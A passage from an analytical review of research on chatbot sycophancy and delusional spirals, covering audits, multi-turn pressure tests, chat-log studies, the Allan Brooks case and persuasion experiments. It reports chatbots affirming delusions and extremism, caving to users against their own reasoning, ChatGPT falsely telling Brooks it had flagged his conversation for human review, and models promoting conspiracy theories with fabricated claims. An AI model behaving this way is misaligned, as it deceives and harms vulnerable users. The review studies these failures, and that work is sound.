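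Across the nine mainstream systems, the average score rose from 1.6 at the first turn to 2.1 at the tenth. One reply in 30 scored 4 or higher. This table covers the eight systems for which Dukić and colleagues report how much the score changed over the conversation.

| System | Average risk | Change from first to tenth turn | Replies scoring 4 or 5, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
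| Grok | 1.3 | +0.1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 1.4 | +0.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | +0.5 | 2 |
| Meta AI | 1.8 | +0.3 | 3 |
| Replika | 2.2 | +0.8 | 6 |
| Nomi | 2.2 | +1.5 | 22 |
| Arya | 4.2 | 0 | 162 |

Two companion apps, Nomi and Replika, accounted for 2.3 of the 4.5 points that the nine systems rose in total, an average of 0.5 each. In some conversations, Nomi's own replies escalated from rejecting an extremist claim at the start to adopting it by the tenth turn. Claude was the only system that consistently de-escalated. Its replies took account of where a series of messages was heading and suggested, for example, that the user talk to someone they trusted.

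The testers' method may explain part of the rise. Only the first two prompts were fixed. After that, analysts followed a loose script and were supposed to improvise when a chatbot validated something harmful or contradicted itself. A chatbot that did either therefore faced harder questions than one that didn't, and its score could rise even if it would have answered those questions the same way at the start. But more extreme users did not get riskier replies overall. The mainstream average was 1.8 with curious users, 1.6 with committed ones and 1.7 with those considering action, so extreme messages alone are unlikely to explain the trend. Putting some of the later prompts at the start of new conversations would show how much the conversation history mattered.

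The comparison between companions and other chatbots has a similar weakness. The researchers set up the companion characters to be "judgement-free", "edgy" and loyal, among other traits, which could encourage them to go along with the user. But Character.ai's companion had the same traits and averaged 1.6, below Gemini's 1.9, so the settings can't fully explain the difference.

#### Arya and deliberate configuration

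Arya produced three times as many high-risk replies as the nine other systems combined. It repeated white Christian nationalist ideas on all three topics and often added conspiracy theories that the tester hadn't asked about.

Training on approval should make a chatbot adapt to its user, but Arya's average risk score was nearly the same with merely curious users (4.3) as with committed extremists (4.1). A sycophantic chatbot would probably have been much milder with the curious users. It is more likely that Gab deliberately built or instructed Arya to promote a worldview, which is also how Dukić and colleagues interpret the result.

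The researchers tested Arya from the outside, so they couldn't inspect its instructions or training. If Gab's users like such replies, training on their approval could have taught Arya to write them for everyone. A tester who posed as an opponent of Gab's politics could check whether Arya adapts its replies to the user, but all the simulated users in this study were at least open to extremist ideas.

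Arya is also a reason to examine the average score and the trend separately. Its replies are extreme from the first one, which leaves little room for escalation. Nomi's average was far lower, but its replies changed as one would expect from a feedback loop. Companies can therefore cause serious harm without any loop, and a high audit score is weak evidence that approval training went wrong.

### New replies to real conversations

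Simulated users can also be unconvincing. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the user apparently kept chatting with GPT-5 while calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, and GPT-5 responded positively. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using chat logs from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots.

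The researchers selected 589 conversation excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, in which the chatbot did things such as endorse a delusion or declare love for the user. At each user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote one reply, which GPT-5.1 graded. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original transcript, so the user's next message was still a response to the original chatbot.

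In the original transcripts, 86% of the graded replies showed delusional behavior. Every newer model the researchers tried had a lower rate, but the rates varied widely, with 16% for GPT-5.4, 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for Grok 4.20 without reasoning. Newer models were not always better than older ones. The rate rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50% for its successor, GPT-4o, before OpenAI's later models improved on both. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged emotional or romantic attachment in 27% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

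#### The effect of a longer history

Moore and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier conversation GPT-5.4 could see. For every 100 extra messages, the rate of delusional behavior rose by about 4 percentage points, and the model discouraged harm about 4 points less often. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% with 350 extra messages. Longer context still had an effect after the researchers accounted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behavior.

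This is stronger evidence that history matters than a rising curve in a simulated conversation would be, because the researchers changed the history themselves. However, only conversations that were already long had 350 earlier messages to add, so the main comparison partly involves different conversations.

#### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet when it answered the same messages again, its rate of delusional behavior was 50% instead of 86%. Moore and colleagues expected some improvement because they had picked these stretches for their bad replies, and results chosen for being unusually bad tend to look better when measured again. They also suggest that the original users' ChatGPT had context the test lacked, such as hidden instructions and memories of other conversations. If so, the test makes chatbots look safer than they are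 in use.

Replaying a transcript has the same limitation as per-turn preference optimization, because both take the conversation so far as given. GPT-5.4 might never have led a user to the point where the replayed stretch begins, or a better reply at the third message might have ended the matter. Replay can also be unfair to a model because, after ten affirming replies in the history, it may continue in that style even if it would not have started it.

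### Holding a correct answer under pressure

Another, narrower group of tests measures how long a chatbot sticks to a correct answer when the user keeps disagreeing. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues recorded how soon and how often a model changed its position in five-turn conversations with prepared objections.

In September 2026, Tang, Wei and colleagues extended this to 25 turns and newer models in *SPINE*. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user who is sure of a false belief, for instance that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The user must make a new argument every turn and may never give in. A conversation ends when the chatbot "collapses", meaning it states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The researchers used 100 false beliefs and 100 stereotypes.

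| Model | False beliefs: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 20% |

These rates include questions, at most 8%, that a model got wrong before the user objected. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own figures may be biased.

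Tang and colleagues correctly conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, but this doesn't show that the models became more likely to collapse as the conversation went on. A collapse ends the conversation, so the share of conversations that have collapsed can only rise with more turns. A model with a constant 5% chance of collapsing at each turn would have collapsed in 23% of conversations by turn 5 and 72% by turn 25.

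If pressure wears a model down, it should collapse at a rising rate in the conversations where it hasn't yet done so. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell. It had 58 conversations left after five turns and collapsed in 20 of them in the next five, but of the 30 left after fifteen turns, it collapsed in only two in the next five. The remaining questions may just have been easier for it to defend. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more like a model being worn down, at least early on. It collapsed in 51 of 100 conversations in the first five turns, then in 42 of the remaining 49 in the next five.

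#### The simulated user's share of the result

How the user argues makes a large difference. When Tang and colleagues replaced their adaptive user with Hong and colleagues' fixed scripts, DeepSeek's collapse rate at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. Emotional appeals were the most effective. A chatbot's position weakened on 44% of the turns that used one, compared with 22% for plain disagreement and 20% for appeals to logic, which were usually flawed.

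Simply repeating a claim seems to have much less effect. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which the user kept repeating the same falsehood. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some wavered between accepting and rejecting it. These are percentages of replies, whereas SPINE counts conversations with at least one collapse. If a model had a 1% chance of affirming the claim in each reply, independently of its other replies, it would do so at least once in 22% of 25-turn conversations. The two results are therefore closer than they look, although the differences in models and arguments still matter.

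Chatbots can also give in much sooner. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) summarizes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave up many of their correct answers about climate change when challenged, most of them at the first objection. In Illingworth's own 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the three chatbots gave in.

#### Giving in without being convinced

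Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, so Tang and colleagues could check whether the user had persuaded the model. Usually the user had not. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of collapses, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left it out.

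Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were pleasing the user rather than forgetting the facts. We might expect this from training that rewards agreement, but we can't tell from this kind of reasoning which stage of training produced the habit. SPINE also doesn't measure escalation, because the user's claim stays the same from the second turn to the last. A chatbot that collapses has stopped resisting, which is one condition for a delusional spiral, but the user would still have to build on its agreement.

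### Corrections that fade

In the November 2026 forum post *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra tested several reminders on models that had begun to affirm a simulated user's delusional claims. Luthra told the model to be honest, told it that its replies had made the user more confident, or asked it to assess its own behavior partway through the conversation. After each reminder, the model openly disagreed with the user, but it returned to affirming the claims within a few turns once the user went back to the original subject.

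The same models criticized those claims correctly when Luthra presented the claims outside the conversation. Removing the emotional content or telling the model that the user held a senior position made no clear difference. Luthra's best guess is that one correction can't outweigh the affirming replies already in the conversation. That would fit Mehta and colleagues' estimate, from real chat logs, that a chatbot's earlier replies have a lasting effect on its later ones.

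Luthra did not test that explanation, and the experiment was small. Most of the reminders went to a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the self-assessments are the model's own reports. An easy test would be to rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies as neutral ones and leave the user's messages unchanged. If corrections then lasted longer, that would show that the earlier affirmations had been shortening their effect.

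### Beliefs, real users and training

None of these audits measures whether a chatbot changes what anyone believes, because every user is either simulated or, in the extremism study, played by a human tester. Kimi K2 is instructed to play a person who is easy to influence, and SPINE's simulated user can't change its position even when the chatbot is right. If the seeker ends a conversation more deluded than it began, this shows how a language model portrays a suggestible person.

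It is also unclear whether audits with simulated users are too pessimistic or too optimistic about chatbots. A simulated user continues to the last turn, while a real one might lose interest sooner, which could make the audits too pessimistic. But 20 turns is short compared with the sessions of some real users, who may come back several times a day. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, which prevented one conversation from influencing the next, and DelusionEval had no memory feature either. Jain and colleagues found that a stored profile makes some models more agreeable, which suggests that tests without memory can be too optimistic.

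The audits can't measure how common bad conversations are, because they begin with a simulated user who is already in trouble or looking for it. The rate of one high-risk reply in 30 applies to users who ask leading questions about Jews, women and migrants. The rate among all users of the same chatbots must be far lower, but calculating it from these tests would require knowing how many people have such conversations.

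#### The same model before and after training

Even with a perfect simulated user, most audits couldn't identify the cause of a chatbot's behavior, because they compare finished products that differ in size, training data, hidden instructions and much else besides the use of approval in training. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini have all been trained on human preferences in some form, yet they behaved very differently. This suggests that such training doesn't determine the outcome by itself, but the comparison can't show whether the training made any one of them worse.

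SPINE comes closest to comparing a model before and after it was trained as an assistant. Tang and colleagues tested three versions of Olmo 3, a small open model: the base version, trained only to predict text, and two versions that its developers had trained further as assistants. With stereotypes, the base version collapsed in 8% of conversations, and the assistant versions in 44% and 62%. Taken at face value, these results mean that the later training made the model much more likely to give in.

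But the base version often got stuck repeating one reply. If that reply contained the correct position, the judge counted the repetition as holding firm. Tang and colleagues therefore leave the base version out of their further analysis and warn against comparing it with the others. Even a base version that could hold a conversation would not settle the question, because turning a text predictor into an assistant involves more than preference training.

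Williams and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison, but their conversations were too short to show escalation. A longer test could run Han and colleagues' three versions of Meta's assistant, which were trained with different weights on hearts, through the same long conversations with simulated users who sometimes accept a correction. This would show whether putting more weight on approval makes replies escalate.

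## Conversation logs and reported cases

Some people who became deluded while using a chatbot have kept their transcripts, which show what they and the chatbot wrote as the delusion grew. Outside researchers have studied a few of these in detail. Anthropic and OpenAI have searched very large numbers of ordinary conversations for signs of similar trouble.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Moore and colleagues later built DelusionEval from logs of this kind.

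Some participants volunteered through a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, for research on whether chatbots cause unintended harm. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organization for people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to read or showed no sign of delusion.

About half of the 19 logs involved home-made scientific theories, such as a method of traveling faster than light, and about half involved discussions of AI sentience. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was about 82, and the longer half of the conversations contained more than 90% of the messages.

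#### How the researchers coded the messages

The team read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes for things that users and chatbots did, and cut the list to 28. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message together with the three before it and rated each code's fit from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of the majority of human coders 77.9% of the time. The model was less reliable on some codes. When two researchers checked all 133 messages it had labeled as expressing violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82. The study's percentages are therefore approximate.

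The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot, for example, told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs.

Moore and colleagues noticed a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased and extended what the user had said, then told the user how special they were and how important the idea was. If a runner said that knee pain was a sign of healing, the chatbot might reply that the runner had found something sports medicine had missed. The chatbot thus makes the claim bolder without the user having to push it.

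#### What came before longer conversations

The researchers also measured how long conversations continued after each kind of message. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. It also tended to be longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, overstated its abilities or ascribed grand significance to the user.

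This comparison can't establish that romance kept people talking. The researchers adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came. For messages at the same relative position, the number left depends only on the conversation's total length. A message at the halfway point has ten messages after it if the conversation is 20 messages long, and 200 if it is 400 messages long. So the result mostly means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people may stay because the chatbot says it loves them, but also that the subject may come up only after hours of talking.

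There is better evidence about the order of events over a few messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply sentience. But a user may express romantic interest when a conversation is already romantic, so this doesn't show whether the user or the chatbot started it.

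### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, at first used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments, according to an account of his case by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast. He came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. This happened in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic April update.

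Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts, which are more than a million words long, with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's claims went well beyond mathematics. It told Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to the US National Security Agency. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. It also told him that the fate of the world was in his hands, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die.

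Brooks repeatedly asked whether any of this was true, including whether ChatGPT was just hyping him up. Jutla and colleagues report that ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real. He was getting repeated support from a single source, like the simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian model.

The spiral lasted around three weeks, and Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks got out of it with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. This fits Luthra's finding that models can criticize a delusion when it appears outside the conversation in which they affirmed it. But Gemini was also a different model, so we can't tell whether the fresh start or the change of model helped Brooks.

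Brooks then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he doubted this, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether any automatic flags exist.

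When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm. The next reply was a general message about AI errors, which encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any incorrect or problematic response.

That advice shows how poorly ratings of single replies fit this kind of complaint. Brooks was reporting three weeks of replies that had built on one another, and a thumbs-down would have marked only one of them. While he still believed in his discovery, he would have had little reason to give one. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the company had a way to detect the problem without his ratings.

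### What selection does to case evidence

Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed, and Adler studied Brooks because the New York Times had written about him. This is a good way to learn how spirals develop, since even a sample of 100,000 ordinary users might contain few spirals as severe as his. Brooks's transcripts alone show that a chatbot can support a delusion for weeks. But we can't estimate from these cases how often this happens, because Moore and colleagues could have collected the same 19 logs whether there were 50 such cases in the world or 500,000.

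Selection also makes it hard to tell which features of a conversation matter. All 19 participants expressed friendship or love for the chatbot and treated it as sentient. This may have contributed to their delusions, or it may be common among people who chat for hundreds of hours. The chatbots also ascribed grand significance in 37.5% of their replies, but if they flattered everyone that often, flattery alone wouldn't explain why these 19 people became deluded and others didn't. A comparison group of people who used the same chatbots just as heavily and stayed well would help, but the study has none.

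### Ordinary conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. They used software to analyze 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, without reading them. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, judgments of right and wrong, or actions.

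One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This category includes conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or gave fabricated information, so the rate for delusions alone is probably lower. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in this category.

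Risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation as mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The researchers say their figures aren't precise.

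#### Whether the conversations escalated

The study also has the broadest evidence so far on whether real conversations escalate. Sharma and colleagues sorted 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs into 132 groups, and Claude judged from a summary of each group how the conversations had developed. In most of them, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users asked for validation, Claude gave it, and users built on what it had said. Claude rarely invented claims outright and more often endorsed what the user already believed.

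A sample of badly distorted conversations tends to show escalation, because many conversations start out mild and have to get worse to be included. But the researchers used the same method to select conversations with distorted moral judgments or actions, and most of those were stable. For example, someone might repeatedly ask Claude whether their partner is in the wrong without the answers becoming more extreme. So selection alone is unlikely to explain why distorted beliefs escalated.

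The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss a belief that grew over several weeks of short chats. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had accepted false beliefs, such as telling Claude that it had opened their eyes. Most of these users still believed what Claude had told them. Such users are unlikely to answer a survey about harm from chatbots, so Moore and colleagues' sample probably overrepresents spirals that have ended.

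#### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values or judgment, but above average when they had accepted a false belief. Ratings therefore seem to drop when users recognize the harm, and to stay the same or even rise when they don't.

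We would expect this if training on approval favored agreement with false beliefs, but it doesn't show that training has this effect. Shapira and colleagues' theorem depends on how different replies to the same conversation would score, while Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations with different users. Someone who is told that their neighbors really are spying on them may give a thumbs-up, but we don't know how that person would have rated a skeptical reply.

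A second test did compare replies to the same conversation. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, such as a firm verdict on a question that the user should decide. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each conversation and used a reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best. Giving the reward model more replies to choose from had little effect on how often the chosen reply was disempowering.

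So this reward model gave Claude little incentive to disempower users, but it didn't discourage such replies either. It probably behaves differently from one trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because its training also covered honesty and harmlessness. The result is evidence that training on human preferences doesn't always make this problem worse.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 had been released shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

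### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, which makes 0.07% about 560,000 people.

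OpenAI warns that its system produces false positives, and with something this rare, even a few can distort the estimate. Suppose the true figure is 0.01% of users, and the system detects all of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. The estimate would then be about 0.07%, seven times the true figure. The system can also miss people who don't mention their symptoms, which could make the estimate too low.

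Even an exact count wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT had made ill, because in any group of 800 million people, some will have psychosis or mania in a given week whether or not they use a chatbot. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many cases would occur anyway, so we can't tell whether 560,000 is high or low.

OpenAI's estimate looks very close to Anthropic's 0.076%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed symptoms, even if ChatGPT responded well, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies could distort beliefs, even if the user was healthy. Both results suggest that serious trouble is rare per user or per conversation, but the number of people affected could still be large. A similar point arises in the dispute over susceptible minorities among feed users.

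### The amplification spiral and its rival

Clinicians have proposed different accounts of how much the chatbot contributes. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, a review published in June 2026, put forward the hypothesis of an "amplification spiral", a term they took from people who had been through one. They propose that three features of chatbots combine to build up a delusion:

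- *Linguistic alignment* is the chatbot's tendency to copy the user's wording and style. When a panicked Gemini user wrote in short, frantic sentences, Gemini's replies, normally longer, became short too.
- *Hyperpersonalized generation* is the writing of new material from the user's own ideas and history. One user asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food, and it claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies.
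- *Sycophancy*, as they use the term, is validating what the user says without checking it against reality.

In their account, the spiral needs a chatbot that sounds like the user, supplies new details for the user's theory and never objects to it. These traits can occur separately, since a chatbot could copy a user's style while disagreeing with everything the user said, or agree without adding anything. A related account, *Technological folie à deux*, describes a loop in which the user's biases and the chatbot's tendencies strengthen a belief on both sides.

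Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis. Studies support each feature separately, but no one has shown that the features combine in this way to produce delusions. They also write that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They cite Moore and colleagues' results on longer conversations as support for the hypothesis, although long conversations could equally result from the user's growing obsession.

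The rival view is that people who are already becoming ill turn to chatbots. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* quotes the psychiatrist Keith Sakata, who describes people bringing a delusional framework to a chatbot, which validates and expands it. On this view, someone who believes their neighbors are spying on them might once have found confirmation in a radio broadcast and now finds it in a chatbot that answers at any hour.

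The two views overlap a good deal. Sakata agrees that chatbots make delusions worse, and Augustin and colleagues distinguish between chatbots that worsen an existing illness and those that set off new symptoms in a healthy person. Stevie Chancellor, who worked on the chat-log study, says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can start the downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

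The main disagreement is over people like Brooks, who had no history of mental illness. Sakata's view implies that many of them had unnoticed early symptoms. Transcripts are a poor way to check this because they begin only when the person opens the app. Medical records and interviews with relatives could show whether sleeplessness or suspicion began before or after the heavy use.

Even a clinical case can be hard to interpret. Augustin and colleagues describe the first published report of new-onset psychosis linked to a chatbot, in which the patient relapsed after returning to the chatbot. But the patient had stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which alone could have caused the relapse.

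Neither view depends on how the chatbot was trained. Augustin and colleagues trace only one of the three features in the amplification spiral, sycophancy, to training on human feedback. They link the copying of style to the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, and any chatbot that can see the conversation so far can personalize its replies. A company that stopped training on approval could therefore still have a chatbot that elaborates on delusions in the users' own words. Transcripts can't show how much difference the change would make, because every reply in them comes from a model that has been through both training stages. To find out, researchers would have to vary only a chatbot's sycophancy and compare what happens to its users.

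## Experiments with people who talk to chatbots

Several teams have come close to doing this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that behave differently and comparing how the people change. Most of these experiments lasted a single sitting, and the longest lasted four weeks.

The researchers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like a chatbot's reply, whether they return to the chatbot, and whether their beliefs change. Suppose a chatbot tells a runner that a sore knee is a sign of progress. The runner may give the reply a thumbs-up, may return the next day and be counted in the company's daily use, and may become more convinced that running on the knee is safe. A delusional spiral requires a change in belief, which can happen even after a conversation the person didn't enjoy. People can also like a reply and return to the chatbot without changing their beliefs.

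### One conversation with an agreeable chatbot

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when a chatbot takes someone's side in a quarrel. In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The agreeable chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. These disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

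After the live chat, people with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a 7-point scale (about 5.2 versus 4.2). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The written replies had larger effects, of 1.5 to 2 points on feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points on willingness to make amends. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

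People seem to act on what chatbots tell them, although writing an apology for a study is easier than delivering one. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' design is that neither chatbot was neutral. Agreement may have raised people's opinion of their own conduct, disapproval may have lowered it, or both. The team tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a second model strip the validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person more,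 or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that part of their effect came from the disapproving chatbot, which may have led some people to see their own mistakes.

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggested that anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, which the journal version softened to "almost anyone", because the effects held across personality traits, demographics and attitudes to AI. This is a good reason to doubt that only fragile people respond, but an average effect can hold in every group the researchers checked even if many people in each group don't respond.

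Political opinions are closer to what critics of feeds worry about. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, using four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, people first stated, for example, how much they supported gun control and how certain they were, and the researchers then assigned them to conditions at random. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. This preference shift went in the direction that the theory of spirals predicts, but it is only one step. Someone who moves from 70 to 75 on a 100-point scale after one agreeable conversation might reach 80 after the next or stay at 75.

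Rathje and colleagues warn that a preference for sycophantic chatbots could create AI "echo chambers", according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. An echo chamber also has to keep out rebuttals, and there is a little evidence that a chatbot's agreement helps do this. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeable or neutral chatbot. Those with the agreeable one felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (by 0.18), though friends and relatives are the people most likely to tell the runner to see a doctor.

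### Chatbots that argue against the user

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A language model then argued against it, using evidence that addressed each person's reasons. The effects were large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, and had changed little two months later. A 2025 follow-up by Boissin and colleagues found similar effects when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the result doesn't depend on deference to a machine.

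In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment and tried to find out why it works. In one study, 903 people rated their confidence in a theory they believed from 0 to 100. Among those who discussed the theory with the chatbot, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points in a control group that chatted about something unrelated. Of the people who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it after the debunking conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

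Few people dropped out, but the rate was higher among those assigned to the debunking conversation (5.1%) than in the control group (2.4%). If people left because the chatbot annoyed them, the effect would look too large. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that no one who left had changed their mind, and the difference between the groups was still 12.5 points.

In the other study, with 1,290 people and 2.9% dropout, the researchers changed the procedure one feature at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them, presenting the exchange as a debate, or halving the length of the replies did not detectably weaken the effect, although the study could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief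 fell by only 3.8 points. In the 903-person study, a single message tailored to the person's reasons, with no back-and-forth, had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

These shifts are much larger than those in the experiments on a copy of YouTube, where slanted recommendations moved opinions by at most 5 points on an equivalent scale. The experiments differed in their topics and participants, and also in their material, since videos are made for a general audience while the chatbot answered what each person had just written.

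### One model, two instructions

A chatbot that can find the best evidence against a theory can presumably also find evidence for it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a model instructed to argue for or against it. In most versions, the instructions also let the model make things up. The table shows how far belief moved on the 100-point scale.

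| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage when the models were free to lie. People seemed unable to tell good evidence from bad during the conversation. About 89% of the factual claims Gemini made in support of the theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, and both models substantially raised belief in the theories.

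GPT-5.2 was the exception. It usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a model that resists such instructions.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, partly because it then sometimes refused or ended up arguing against them. But it could still raise real people's belief in the theories with true but misleadingly chosen facts, as Chandra and colleagues' simulations had suggested a truthful sycophant could.

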